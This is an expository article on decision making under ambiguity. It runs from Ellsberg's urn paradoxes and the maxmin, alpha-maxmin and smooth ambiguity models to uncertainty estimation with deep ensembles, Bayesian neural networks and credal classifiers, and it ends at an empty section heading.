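# Sets of probabilities and attitudes to ambiguity in trained AI systems

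## Known odds, unknown odds and sets of probabilities

In decision theory, a chooser faces risk when she knows the odds of an event and ambiguity when she does not. Betting on an honest roulette wheel involves risk, while betting on a match in a sport she has never watched involves ambiguity. One tradition assigns a single probability to every uncertain event, even when the odds are unknown, while another uses a set of probabilities wherever the evidence leaves the odds open. Economists and statisticians developed both approaches with human choosers in mind, and both now have counterparts in trained AI systems. Some classifiers (programs that sort images or records into classes) give a range of probabilities where an ordinary classifier gives one figure, and researchers have offered language models the bets that economists offer to people.

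### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard examples in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In the first, a person faces two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. The person can check that one urn holds exactly 50 of each colour. The person does not know the ratio in the other urn, which could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from the chosen urn is that colour, and nothing otherwise.

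Most people did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. Ellsberg then asked them to choose between the urns, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. A majority preferred the known urn both times, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn both times. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits either pattern. Let q be the probability that someone in the majority gives to red from the unknown urn. She prefers to bet on red from the known urn, so q is below 1/2. But she also prefers to bet on black from the known urn, so 1 − q is below 1/2 and q is above 1/2.

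His other example uses only one urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. There are four bets, in two pairs.

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

When asked to choose between red and black, people commonly choose red. When asked to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", they commonly choose "black or yellow". No single probability distribution yields both choices.

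1. Let r, b and y be the chooser's probabilities for red, black and yellow, which sum to 1. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the chooser.
2. The expected utility of each bet is then the total probability of its winning colours: r for red, b for black, r + y for red or yellow, and b + y for black or yellow.
3. Taking red over black means r > b.
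4. Taking "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means b + y > r + y. Subtracting y from both sides leaves b > r, which contradicts step 3.

The argument doesn't depend on a third of the balls being red. It also doesn't depend on how much the chooser likes money, because every bet has the same two prizes. The reverse pattern, choosing black and "red or yellow", is inconsistent with any single probability distribution for the same reason.

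Subtracting y produces the contradiction. Yellow pays the same within each pair of bets, so it should not affect either choice. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory Ellsberg was testing, made this idea an axiom and called it the sure-thing principle. He proved that anyone whose preferences obey his seven axioms chooses as if by one probability distribution and one utility function. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) restates the four bets as bets on a race between horses A, B and C. Horse C pays the same within each pair, so only the payoffs on A and B give information about preference. The axiom sounds hard to reject in this form, but many of the people Ellsberg questioned rejected it, and continued to do so after he showed them the conflict. He counted Savage among them. Others, such as the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms.

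This evidence was informal. Ellsberg described his conditions as "absolutely nonexperimental" and gave no counts. The derivation needs both choices, because either one alone is consistent with ordinary probabilities. A person who takes red over black, for example, may believe that the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls. The derivation also assumes that the contents of the urn do not depend on the bet. A person who suspects that the experimenter fills the urn after hearing her colour can avoid unknown urns on both colours and still hold an ordinary probability. Ellsberg himself remarked that subjects may wonder whether someone has rigged the urn.

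### From two kinds of uncertainty to a credal set

Drawing red from the 50–50 urn is a case of risk, because its chance is known to be 1/2. Drawing red from the other urn is a case of ambiguity, because its chance could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The three-colour urn involves both, since red has a chance of exactly 1/3 and black has a chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Ellsberg defined ambiguity more broadly than unknown urn contents, tying it to the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of a person's information. A question can therefore be more ambiguous to someone with many conflicting expert reports than to someone with a small, clean sample.

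Machine learning researchers make a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, so more data would not remove it. After a million draws with replacement from the 50–50 urn, the next ball still has a 1/2 chance of being red. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A thousand draws with replacement from the unknown urn would normally be enough to estimate its share of red balls to within about three percentage points. If the share turned out to be 70%, the remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric, because every later draw would still have a 30% chance of being black.

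Epistemic uncertainty does not in itself call for a set of probabilities. A chooser can hold a single prior (the probability distribution she starts from before seeing data) that gives equal weight to each of the 101 possible mixes of the unknown urn. Her probability of red on the first draw is then 0.5, the same as for the known urn. But if the first ball is red and she puts it back, her probability that the next is red rises to 0.67 for the unknown urn and stays at 0.5 for the known one. Savage's theory allows all of this, although, as Pawitan and Lee point out, it does not distinguish uncertainty about a fixed unknown quantity from uncertainty about a random outcome.

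Those who think one prior claims too much use a credal set instead: a closed, convex set of probability distributions used together to represent one state of belief. For the three-colour urn Ellsberg wrote the set down directly. Listing the chances of red, black and yellow in that order, it contains every distribution

(1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ between 0 and 2/3.

A closed set contains its endpoints, which here are the urn with no black balls and the urn with no yellow ones. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Only 61 mixes are physically possible, from 0 to 60 black balls, and the averages fill the gaps between them.

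The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Black has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. Red has 1/3 for both. "Red or yellow" has lower probability 1/3 and upper probability 1. Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary ones do. For example, black and yellow each have lower probability 0, but "black or yellow" has lower probability 2/3. An event's upper probability and the lower probability of its opposite always sum to 1. Here, the upper probability of black is 2/3 and the lower probability of "red or yellow" is 1/3.

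A list of such bounds can contain less information than the set itself. For example, an urn holds 90 balls in three colours, with at most 60 of any one colour. One person considers every such mix possible, while another allows only the mixes 60–30–0, 0–60–30 and 30–0–60 and their averages. Both will report that each colour has a chance between 0 and 2/3, even though their sets differ.

### Four rules for choosing

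Subjective expected utility is the rule behind Savage's theory. It gives a bet f the value

V(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where s runs over the possible states (here the colours), p(s) is the chooser's single probability for state s, f(s) is the prize that f pays in that state, and u is utility. The chooser takes the bet with the highest value. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses the rule as a yardstick for language models' choices and adds a point that is easy to miss: when several options tie for the highest value, the rule permits any of them.

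Maxmin expected utility keeps the same sum and replaces the single p with a credal set C:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

The chooser finds each bet's lowest expected utility over the set, then takes the bet for which this minimum is highest. The table applies both rules to the three-colour urn, with Ellsberg's utilities of 6 for $100 and 0 for $0. The two middle columns use single priors, and the last uses the full set.

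| Bet on | Single prior: 30 black, 30 yellow | Single prior: 20 black, 40 yellow | Maxmin over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| black | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 4 | 4.67 | 2 |
| black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the even prior, both pairs are ties. With the prior that leans towards yellow, the chooser takes red and then "red or yellow", which is consistent but differs from the common pattern. Maxmin gives the common pattern because it values each bet by its worst distribution, and no single distribution is worst for both black and "red or yellow". The lowest value for black comes from the urn with no black balls, and the lowest value for "red or yellow" comes from the urn with no yellow balls.

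Ties could produce the common pattern without any dislike of ambiguity. A chooser with the even prior who breaks ties by coin toss will show that pattern one time in four, and the reverse pattern equally often. Ellsberg partly answered this objection by reporting that many people still preferred to bet on red from the known urn after he cut its red balls from 50 to 49, and still preferred red in the three-colour urn after he removed one red ball. Someone who was only breaking ties would switch as soon as one side became slightly better.

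Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, worked out which preferences the maxmin rule represents. Their first main condition weakens the usual independence axiom, requiring only that mixing two options with the same constant option not change the preference between them. The second, uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. If a fair coin picks the colour for her, she wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, and the condition requires her to like this at least as much as either bet alone. Together with some routine requirements, these conditions hold exactly when a person chooses as if she ranked options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique unless she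 is indifferent between all options.

The words "as if" matter, because a set inferred from choices need not be the set of distributions a person thinks possible. Ellsberg's own rule shows this. He had the chooser form a best estimate and then mix two numbers, the expected utility under that estimate and the lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = ρ · (estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (minimum),

with ρ standing for confidence in the estimate. At ρ = 1/4, and with an even split as the estimate, the four bets are worth 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. Someone who uses plain maxmin, but who believes that the chance of black lies between 1/12 and 7/12, arrives at exactly the same numbers. The first person admits the full range and trusts her estimate a little. The second admits a narrower range and is as cautious as the rule allows. Their bets will never tell them apart.

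The alpha-weighted form lets the best case count as well:

V(f) = α · (minimum over C) + (1 − α) · (maximum over C).

*From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026), which introduces a set of urn experiments on language models, credits the model to Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004). At α = 1 the chooser looks only at the worst case, which is maxmin, and at α = 0 only at the best case. In the three-colour urn, the bet on black is worth 4(1 − α), against 2 for red, and "red or yellow" is worth 6 − 4α, against 4 for "black or yellow". The common pattern therefore appears when α is above 1/2, and the reverse pattern when it is below. At α = 1/2 the chooser still holds the full set of probabilities but is indifferent within both pairs.

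The smooth ambiguity model takes another route. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give a bet the value

V(f) = Σ μ(π) · φ( Σ π(s) · u(f(s)) ).

Here π ranges over the distributions the chooser thinks relevant, μ(π) is the weight she gives each, and φ is an increasing function applied to each expected utility before averaging. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to subjective expected utility under the weighted average of the distributions. If φ bends downwards, like a square root, variation in a bet's expected utility across the distributions lowers its value. Suppose a chooser gives weight 1/2 to "no black balls" and 1/2 to "no yellow balls", and let φ be the square root. Red is then worth 1.41 and black 1.00, while "red or yellow" is worth 1.93 and "black or yellow" 2.00, which is the common pattern again.

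This model is appealing because it separates ambiguity from the chooser's attitude to it. Klibanoff and colleagues treat ambiguity as part of the chooser's beliefs (μ and the distributions under it) and use φ to capture the attitude. Maxmin with a given set is the limiting case in which ambiguity aversion becomes infinite. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the model an axiomatic foundation and studied the case in which the chooser believes that observation could reveal the true distribution, as repeated draws from an urn would.

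A chooser who follows the smooth model can show Ellsberg's pattern without a credal set in the strict sense, using only one weighting over several distributions and a curved φ. If the pattern is deliberate and the urn is not rigged, it is therefore evidence against subjective expected utility, but it does not establish which model should replace it.

### Holding a set and disliking its width

Two questions about how a person or machine makes choices are easily confused: whether it represents a set of probabilities at all, and whether its choices penalise the width of that set, so that an option loses value because its odds are unknown.

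A chooser can hold a set of probabilities without avoiding ambiguous bets. Suppose it considers all 61 possible mixes of the three-colour urn, reports "between 0 and 2/3" when asked for the probability of black, and values each bet by its average over the mixes. The average urn has 30 balls of each colour, so the chooser is indifferent within both pairs of bets. Ellsberg observed that averaging in this way does not break Savage's axioms. The chooser's choices match those of someone with a single even prior, so evidence that it holds a set has to come from elsewhere, such as its reports or internal workings. Similarly, the designers of a classifier that outputs a set of probabilities must still pick a rule for turning the set into a label.

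An agent can also prefer known odds without having a set of probabilities. A woman who is sure that the unknown urn holds 30 red balls will bet on red from the known urn. She has one prior and no dislike of ambiguity, and she would choose the unknown urn for a bet on black. Ellsberg similarly distinguished expecting the worst from acting as if the worst were somewhat more likely than one's best estimate. A program could also give both colours in both urns a probability of 1/2 and have one extra instruction, to take the known urn whenever the description of the other contains the word "unknown". It would prefer known odds on either colour, which would make it ambiguity-averse by the usual behavioural definition even though it has no set of probabilities.

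A third possibility is that a set of probabilities leaves the chooser with no ranking of the bets. Helzner describes this reading of the urns, which comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, alongside two better-known ones. One treats people's answers as a bias, and the other, Ellsberg's, treats them as a reasonable response to poor information. On Levi's account, the chooser may regard red and black as not comparable, because black is the better bet under some distributions in her set and the worse one under others. Her apparent violation of the sure-thing principle is then how she picks when she has no preference.

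For this reason, using urns does not by itself make a task a test of ambiguity aversion. Helzner says explicitly that his own experiments with language models did not test for it. His statistical model assigned a single probability to each outcome, including those with unknown odds, so it could not separate a response to ambiguity from a response to expected utility.

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After this initial training, post-training fine-tunes the model on instructions, human preferences or rewards, which changes which replies are probable. The next-token probabilities always form a single distribution, but they are probabilities of words. A model may give the reply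 "the known urn" a probability of 0.9, and that figure need not be an estimate of the chance of drawing red. Its most probable reply may also be a range, such as "between 0 and 2/3".

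## Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary image classifier, like a language model, gives one probability distribution per input, but over classes instead of tokens. A network trained on handwritten digits turns any picture, even a picture of a letter, into ten probabilities that sum to 1. You can't tell from those ten numbers whether the training data contained anything similar. Two established methods provide more information. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) instead of one fixed setting. Both methods produce multiple distributions for each input and normally average them into one before use.

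### Training several networks

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to raise the probability that the network gives to the correct labels of the training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well, so two runs from different starting points end with different weights, and their predictions can differ on unfamiliar inputs.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presents a three-step method that uses this variation to estimate uncertainty.

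1. Give M networks of the same design different random starting weights. They suggest M = 5.
2. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
3. For a new input x, run every network and average the probabilities for each class y:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y | x),

where p_m is the distribution from member m and the sum runs over all M members.

Older ensemble methods often trained each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that sampling this way made their ensembles worse. The members of their ensembles differ only in starting weights and data order. They also tried training on slightly altered inputs that push the network towards mistakes, which helped on some datasets but was not essential.

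On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. Computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks, since each one is trained, stored and run on new inputs separately. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), using more than ten networks brings little further improvement.

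### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian treats the weights of a network much as a bettor might treat the unknown mix of balls in Ellsberg's urn. She starts with a prior p(w) over weight settings w, typically a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. After seeing the training data D she updates it by Bayes' rule to a posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

Here p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the training labels, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Her prediction for a new input is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation after averaging over hypotheses weighted by prior and evidence:

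p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

There are 101 hypotheses about the urn, so the average is a short sum. For a modern network, which can have millions of weights, the average is an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Researchers approximate it in four main ways.

- Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) describes the fitting step, which adjusts the Gaussian to minimise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior (a measure of how far one distribution is from another).
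- The Laplace approximation finds a peak of the posterior and places a Gaussian there, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from the peak.
- Monte Carlo dropout starts from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. The user leaves dropout on after training, runs the network many times on the same input and averages the results.
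- Sampling methods draw many weight settings from the posterior itself. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact of these in common use, simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and records where it goes.

Some of these methods are Bayesian only in a loose sense. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that dropout gives a posterior when the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, because any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) explain a different weakness of the Gaussian methods in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* A single Gaussian has one peak, while the posterior of a neural network has a complicated shape with many good regions. An ensemble covers several peaks but represents each by a single point.

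Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian depends partly on how the term is defined. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an ensemble can be interpreted as Bayesian after small changes to the training penalty on the network's weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stressed that the two methods have different purposes. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is true and gives it more weight as data accumulate. An ensemble weights its members equally and may do better when none of them is right.

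### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

With several distributions for one input, it is possible to ask how much of the uncertainty comes from differences between them. The usual tool is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its averaged prediction. The average entropy of the members stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and the epistemic uncertainty is what remains:

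epistemic = H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m).

Suppose two three-member ensembles estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour. The members of the split ensemble give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while all three members of the unanimous ensemble give 0.5.

| | Split ensemble | Unanimous ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of each member | 0.47, 1, 0.47 | 1, 1, 1 |
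| Average entropy of members | 0.65 | 1 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.35 bits | 0 |

If someone learned which of the three members was right, and each was equally likely to be, her uncertainty about the scan would fall by 0.35 bits on average, from 1 bit to 0.65. In the unanimous ensemble, learning this would not reduce her uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty in general this way, as the uncertainty that an available experiment would be expected to remove.

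Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member's prediction from the average prediction. That sum is the epistemic uncertainty multiplied by the number of members. When they trained an ensemble on digits and tested it on letters, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits.

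Variance gives a similar split. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) measures the uncertainty of one distribution by 1 − Σ p(y)², and shows that the uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance between them. For the split ensemble, the total of 0.50 is an average of 0.29 plus a variance of 0.21. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) notes that researchers tend to report the entropy version for Bayesian networks and the variance version for ensembles, which makes the two kinds of model hard to compare.

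The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" also depend on which hypotheses the analyst includes. A coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty, but a person who knew the physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider uncertainty about weights too narrow a definition of epistemic uncertainty for language models. If a user's request is ambiguous, a clarification reduces the uncertainty about the answer while the weights stay the same. The same entropy formula covers this case, with possible clarifications in place of ensemble members. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that Hou and colleagues (2024) calculated the difference in this formula and labelled it aleatoric, even though they proposed to reduce it by asking the user.

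The prior also affects the split. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior over weights favours networks that make very confident predictions. For some test images, their sampler moved between networks that gave the correct class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it one near 0. The average could still be well calibrated, but under the entropy formula nearly all of the uncertainty about such an image would count as lack of knowledge, even if the image was so blurred that more training data would not help.

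### What averaging discards

Averaging the members also settles how the system will act. Let u(a, y) be the utility of taking action a when the true class is y. Each member implies an expected utility for a, and the mean of these over the ensemble is

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) u(a, y) = Σ_y p̄(y) u(a, y),

where p̄ is the averaged distribution. The individual members have dropped out of the right-hand side. Anyone who ranks actions in this way behaves exactly like a person with the single distribution p̄ who follows subjective expected utility. The same argument applies to a Bayesian network, with the integral in place of the sum.

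The two ensembles in the example resemble Ellsberg's urns. The split ensemble corresponds to an urn that may hold 90%, 50% or 10% red balls, and the unanimous one to an urn that certainly holds 50%. Suppose a bet has utility 6 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The members' probabilities are symmetric around 0.5, so the values below are the same for a bet that there is a tumour and a bet that there isn't.

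| Rule | Split ensemble | Unanimous ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the averaged prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Smooth ambiguity model, φ = square root | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Maxmin over the members | 0.6 | 3 |

Averaging ranks the ensembles equally. Maxmin and the smooth model rank the unanimous ensemble higher whichever side the bet is on, which matches the common pattern of choices in Ellsberg's problem. All three rules use the same member predictions, and standard practice is to average them.

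Programs can still use the disagreement among an ensemble's members. Engineers use it to choose which examples to label next, and could instruct a system to pass a scan to a doctor whenever epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.2 bits. Such a system would treat the two ensembles differently, but only because of the added instruction.

Disagreement can also matter to a single-prior agent that expects to learn. As with the unknown urn, one observation changes the odds. If a Bayesian starts with equal weight on each member, one confirmed tumour raises her probability for an identical scan from 0.5 to 0.71 with the split ensemble, but leaves it at 0.5 with the unanimous one. This gives her a reason, unrelated to ambiguity aversion, to test the split case first. An ordinary deep ensemble does not update in this way, because its members keep equal weights.

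Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, object to averaging on principle. They argue that it merges several distinct possibilities into one estimate and hides the difference between known and unknown odds. They also object to the prior, because a Bayesian must distribute a fixed amount of belief even where she has no knowledge. A designer can meet the objection to averaging by keeping the ensemble members separate, for example by building a credal set from them, but the objection to the prior applies to Bayesian networks however their output is used. Manchingal and colleagues develop set-based classifiers themselves, so they have a stake in the answer.

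### Performance on altered data

Researchers cannot look up a network's true uncertainty, so they test the network on data that differ from its training data, where its confidence should fall as its accuracy does. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on clean photographs from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They then tested the classifiers on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

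One of the scores for each method is expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, measured within bands of predictions grouped by confidence. A score of 0 means perfect calibration. The table gives the median and upper quartile over the distorted test sets. Temperature scaling is a correction that takes little compute and softens a trained network's probabilities by a factor chosen on held-out data.

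| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

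Every method got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Ensembles held up best under heavy distortion. Most of the benefit came from the first five members.

The ranking of methods varied by dataset. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems. On a dataset of 37 million advertising records, the ensemble's median calibration error was no better than a single network's (0.100 against 0.097), but the ensemble had a better Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Dropout overtook ensembles on the Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

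These results measure only the quality of the averaged prediction, so a single network with the same outputs would have scored just as well. They are evidence that averaging several networks gives a better single distribution, but they don't show whether the spread between the members carries information of its own.

### Comparison with a sampled posterior

If the members resembled draws from a Bayesian posterior, that would be one reason to trust the spread of their predictions. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues built the best reference they could by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer network, using 512 specialised chips. The CIFAR-10 run alone took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They then compared methods that need less computation with this reference.

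Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and the reference choose the same class. Total variation is the average distance between their probabilities, where 0 means they are identical. The row for the reference compares one of its three runs with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement with reference | Total variation | Accuracy, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (reference) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
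| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cheaper sampling) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The ensemble, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the reference than variational inference did, but it was clearly further from the reference than the reference's own runs were from each other. The most surprising result is in the last column. On distorted images the reference was the least accurate of all, no better than a single network. The ensemble's strength on altered data therefore can't come from closely matching the posterior.

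The reference was somewhat better than an ensemble at detecting when an image came from a different dataset. Izmailov and colleagues measured this by the probability that such an image gets lower confidence than a familiar one. For photographs of house numbers, this probability was 0.88 for the reference and 0.85 for the ensemble. A specialised detection method reached 0.99.

The reference samples, pooled from three runs, may not represent the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that about 91% of the samples' predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence check, but some individual weights clearly failed. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the published samples and found that accuracy on some distortions differed by up to 8% between the three runs, far more than it varied within a run. Each run therefore seems to have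 explored a different region.

Another puzzle concerns the width of the posterior. A tempered posterior raises Bayes' formula to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) · p(w))^(1/T).

At temperature T = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. At lower temperatures it concentrates on the best-fitting weights, so the sampled networks differ less. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) reported that such "cold" posteriors predict better, and that the ordinary posterior could do worse than a single trained network. If so, networks sampled from the ordinary posterior with the usual priors disagree too much, and estimates of epistemic uncertainty based on them are too large.

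Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly flipped or cropped copies of training images. When they ran Wenzel's code without it, the effect disappeared. A plausible explanation is that the copies add information that the standard formula leaves out, so the posterior is too wide and a lower temperature compensates. On a dataset of film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. But colder posteriors made predictions more robust to noisy inputs. The disagreement in a Bayesian network thus depends on the temperature, and the temperature that predicts best changes with the training method and the test data.

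### Whether diversity adds anything to size

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one network, and a single network of that size might do as well. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the width of their networks and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion. They took this as a sign that the ensemble's advantage did not come from capacity alone.

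Abe and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing models of more similar quality. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks (a common image classifier) with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set for the same classes. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, mostly on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as between two ensembles of equal quality. The two studies are compatible, because a network of twice the width need not perform as well as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues say that matching an ensemble with one network isn't always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions.

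Abe and colleagues' results on disagreement bear more directly on sets of probabilities. If variance between members measures lack of knowledge, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones even when the individual members are equally unsure about both. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Variance was higher on unfamiliar images, but among images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images because each was less sure about them, and a single network gives that information too.

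The Brier score of the averaged prediction is always better than the members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions. In the split ensemble, the members score 0.71 on average if there is a tumour and the averaged prediction scores 0.50, an improvement of 0.21. The improvement is the same if there is no tumour. Since the variance measures how much averaging helps, it is unsurprising that it also tracks the benefit of a larger network.

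Abe and colleagues warn against treating ensemble members as true samples from a posterior or relying on the members' disagreement to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They attribute these problems to the approximation, not to Bayesian reasoning. In a case where they could do exact Bayesian inference, the posterior variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after they controlled for noise.

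## Classifiers that output sets of probabilities

A credal classifier outputs a set of class distributions, whereas averaging an ensemble's predictions produces only one. A separate rule then uses the set to choose a label. Statisticians built such classifiers from simple counts long before researchers adapted the idea to neural networks, and using counts makes it easy to see where the set comes from.

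### Counts and a set of priors

Suppose a clinic's records contain five cases like a new one, three of class A and two of class B. A Bayesian who wants the probability that the new case is A starts with a prior over the unknown shares of the two classes. The usual prior for counts, the Dirichlet distribution, works like a number s of imaginary earlier cases, of which a share t were in class A. After N real cases, n of them in class A, the posterior predictive probability of A is

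p(A) = (n + s·t) / (N + s).

With s = 2 and t = 1/2, there is one imaginary case of each class and p(A) is 4/7, or 0.57. But the records give no reason to prefer t = 1/2 to other values. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley published in 1996, keeps s fixed and allows every t between 0 and 1. The lower probability of A is then n/(N + s) and the upper probability is (n + s)/(N + s). The model is an example of a general method that *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior in a credal set to produce a credal set of posteriors.

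The table compares the five cases with a record of 100 cases, using s = 2 for both.

| Record | Single prior, t = 1/2 | Range for A | Range for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 cases in A | 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| 57 of 100 cases in A | 0.57 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

The single prior gives the same figure for both records, but the range is much narrower for the longer one. With five cases, B is more probable for any t below 1/4, so a credal classifier returns both classes. With 100 cases, A is more probable for every value of t, so the classifier returns only A. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) explains that set-valued answers occur in particular when the most probable class depends on the prior.

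Real cases also have features, such as age group or test results. The naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class. It multiplies the probability of the class by the share of that class's past cases that had each feature value. Zaffalon (2001) used the imprecise Dirichlet model to turn this into the naive credal classifier. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, give the probability of feature value a within class c as

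p(a | c) = (n(a, c) + s·t(a, c)) / (n(c) + s·t(c)),

where n counts real cases and s·t counts imaginary ones. To compare two classes, the program searches for the prior that is least favourable to the first class. If the first class is still more probable than the second, the program drops the second. One consequence is that a class with no past cases showing one of the new case's feature values cannot eliminate any other class, because some priors in the set make that class almost impossible.

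Missing data can widen the set further. If a patient's smoking status is missing and nobody knows why, Corani and Zaffalon's program tries every possible status and drops a class only if it loses under all of them. They recommend this only for features whose values may be missing for reasons related to those values, because the answers can otherwise become too vague to use.

### Rules for choosing from a set

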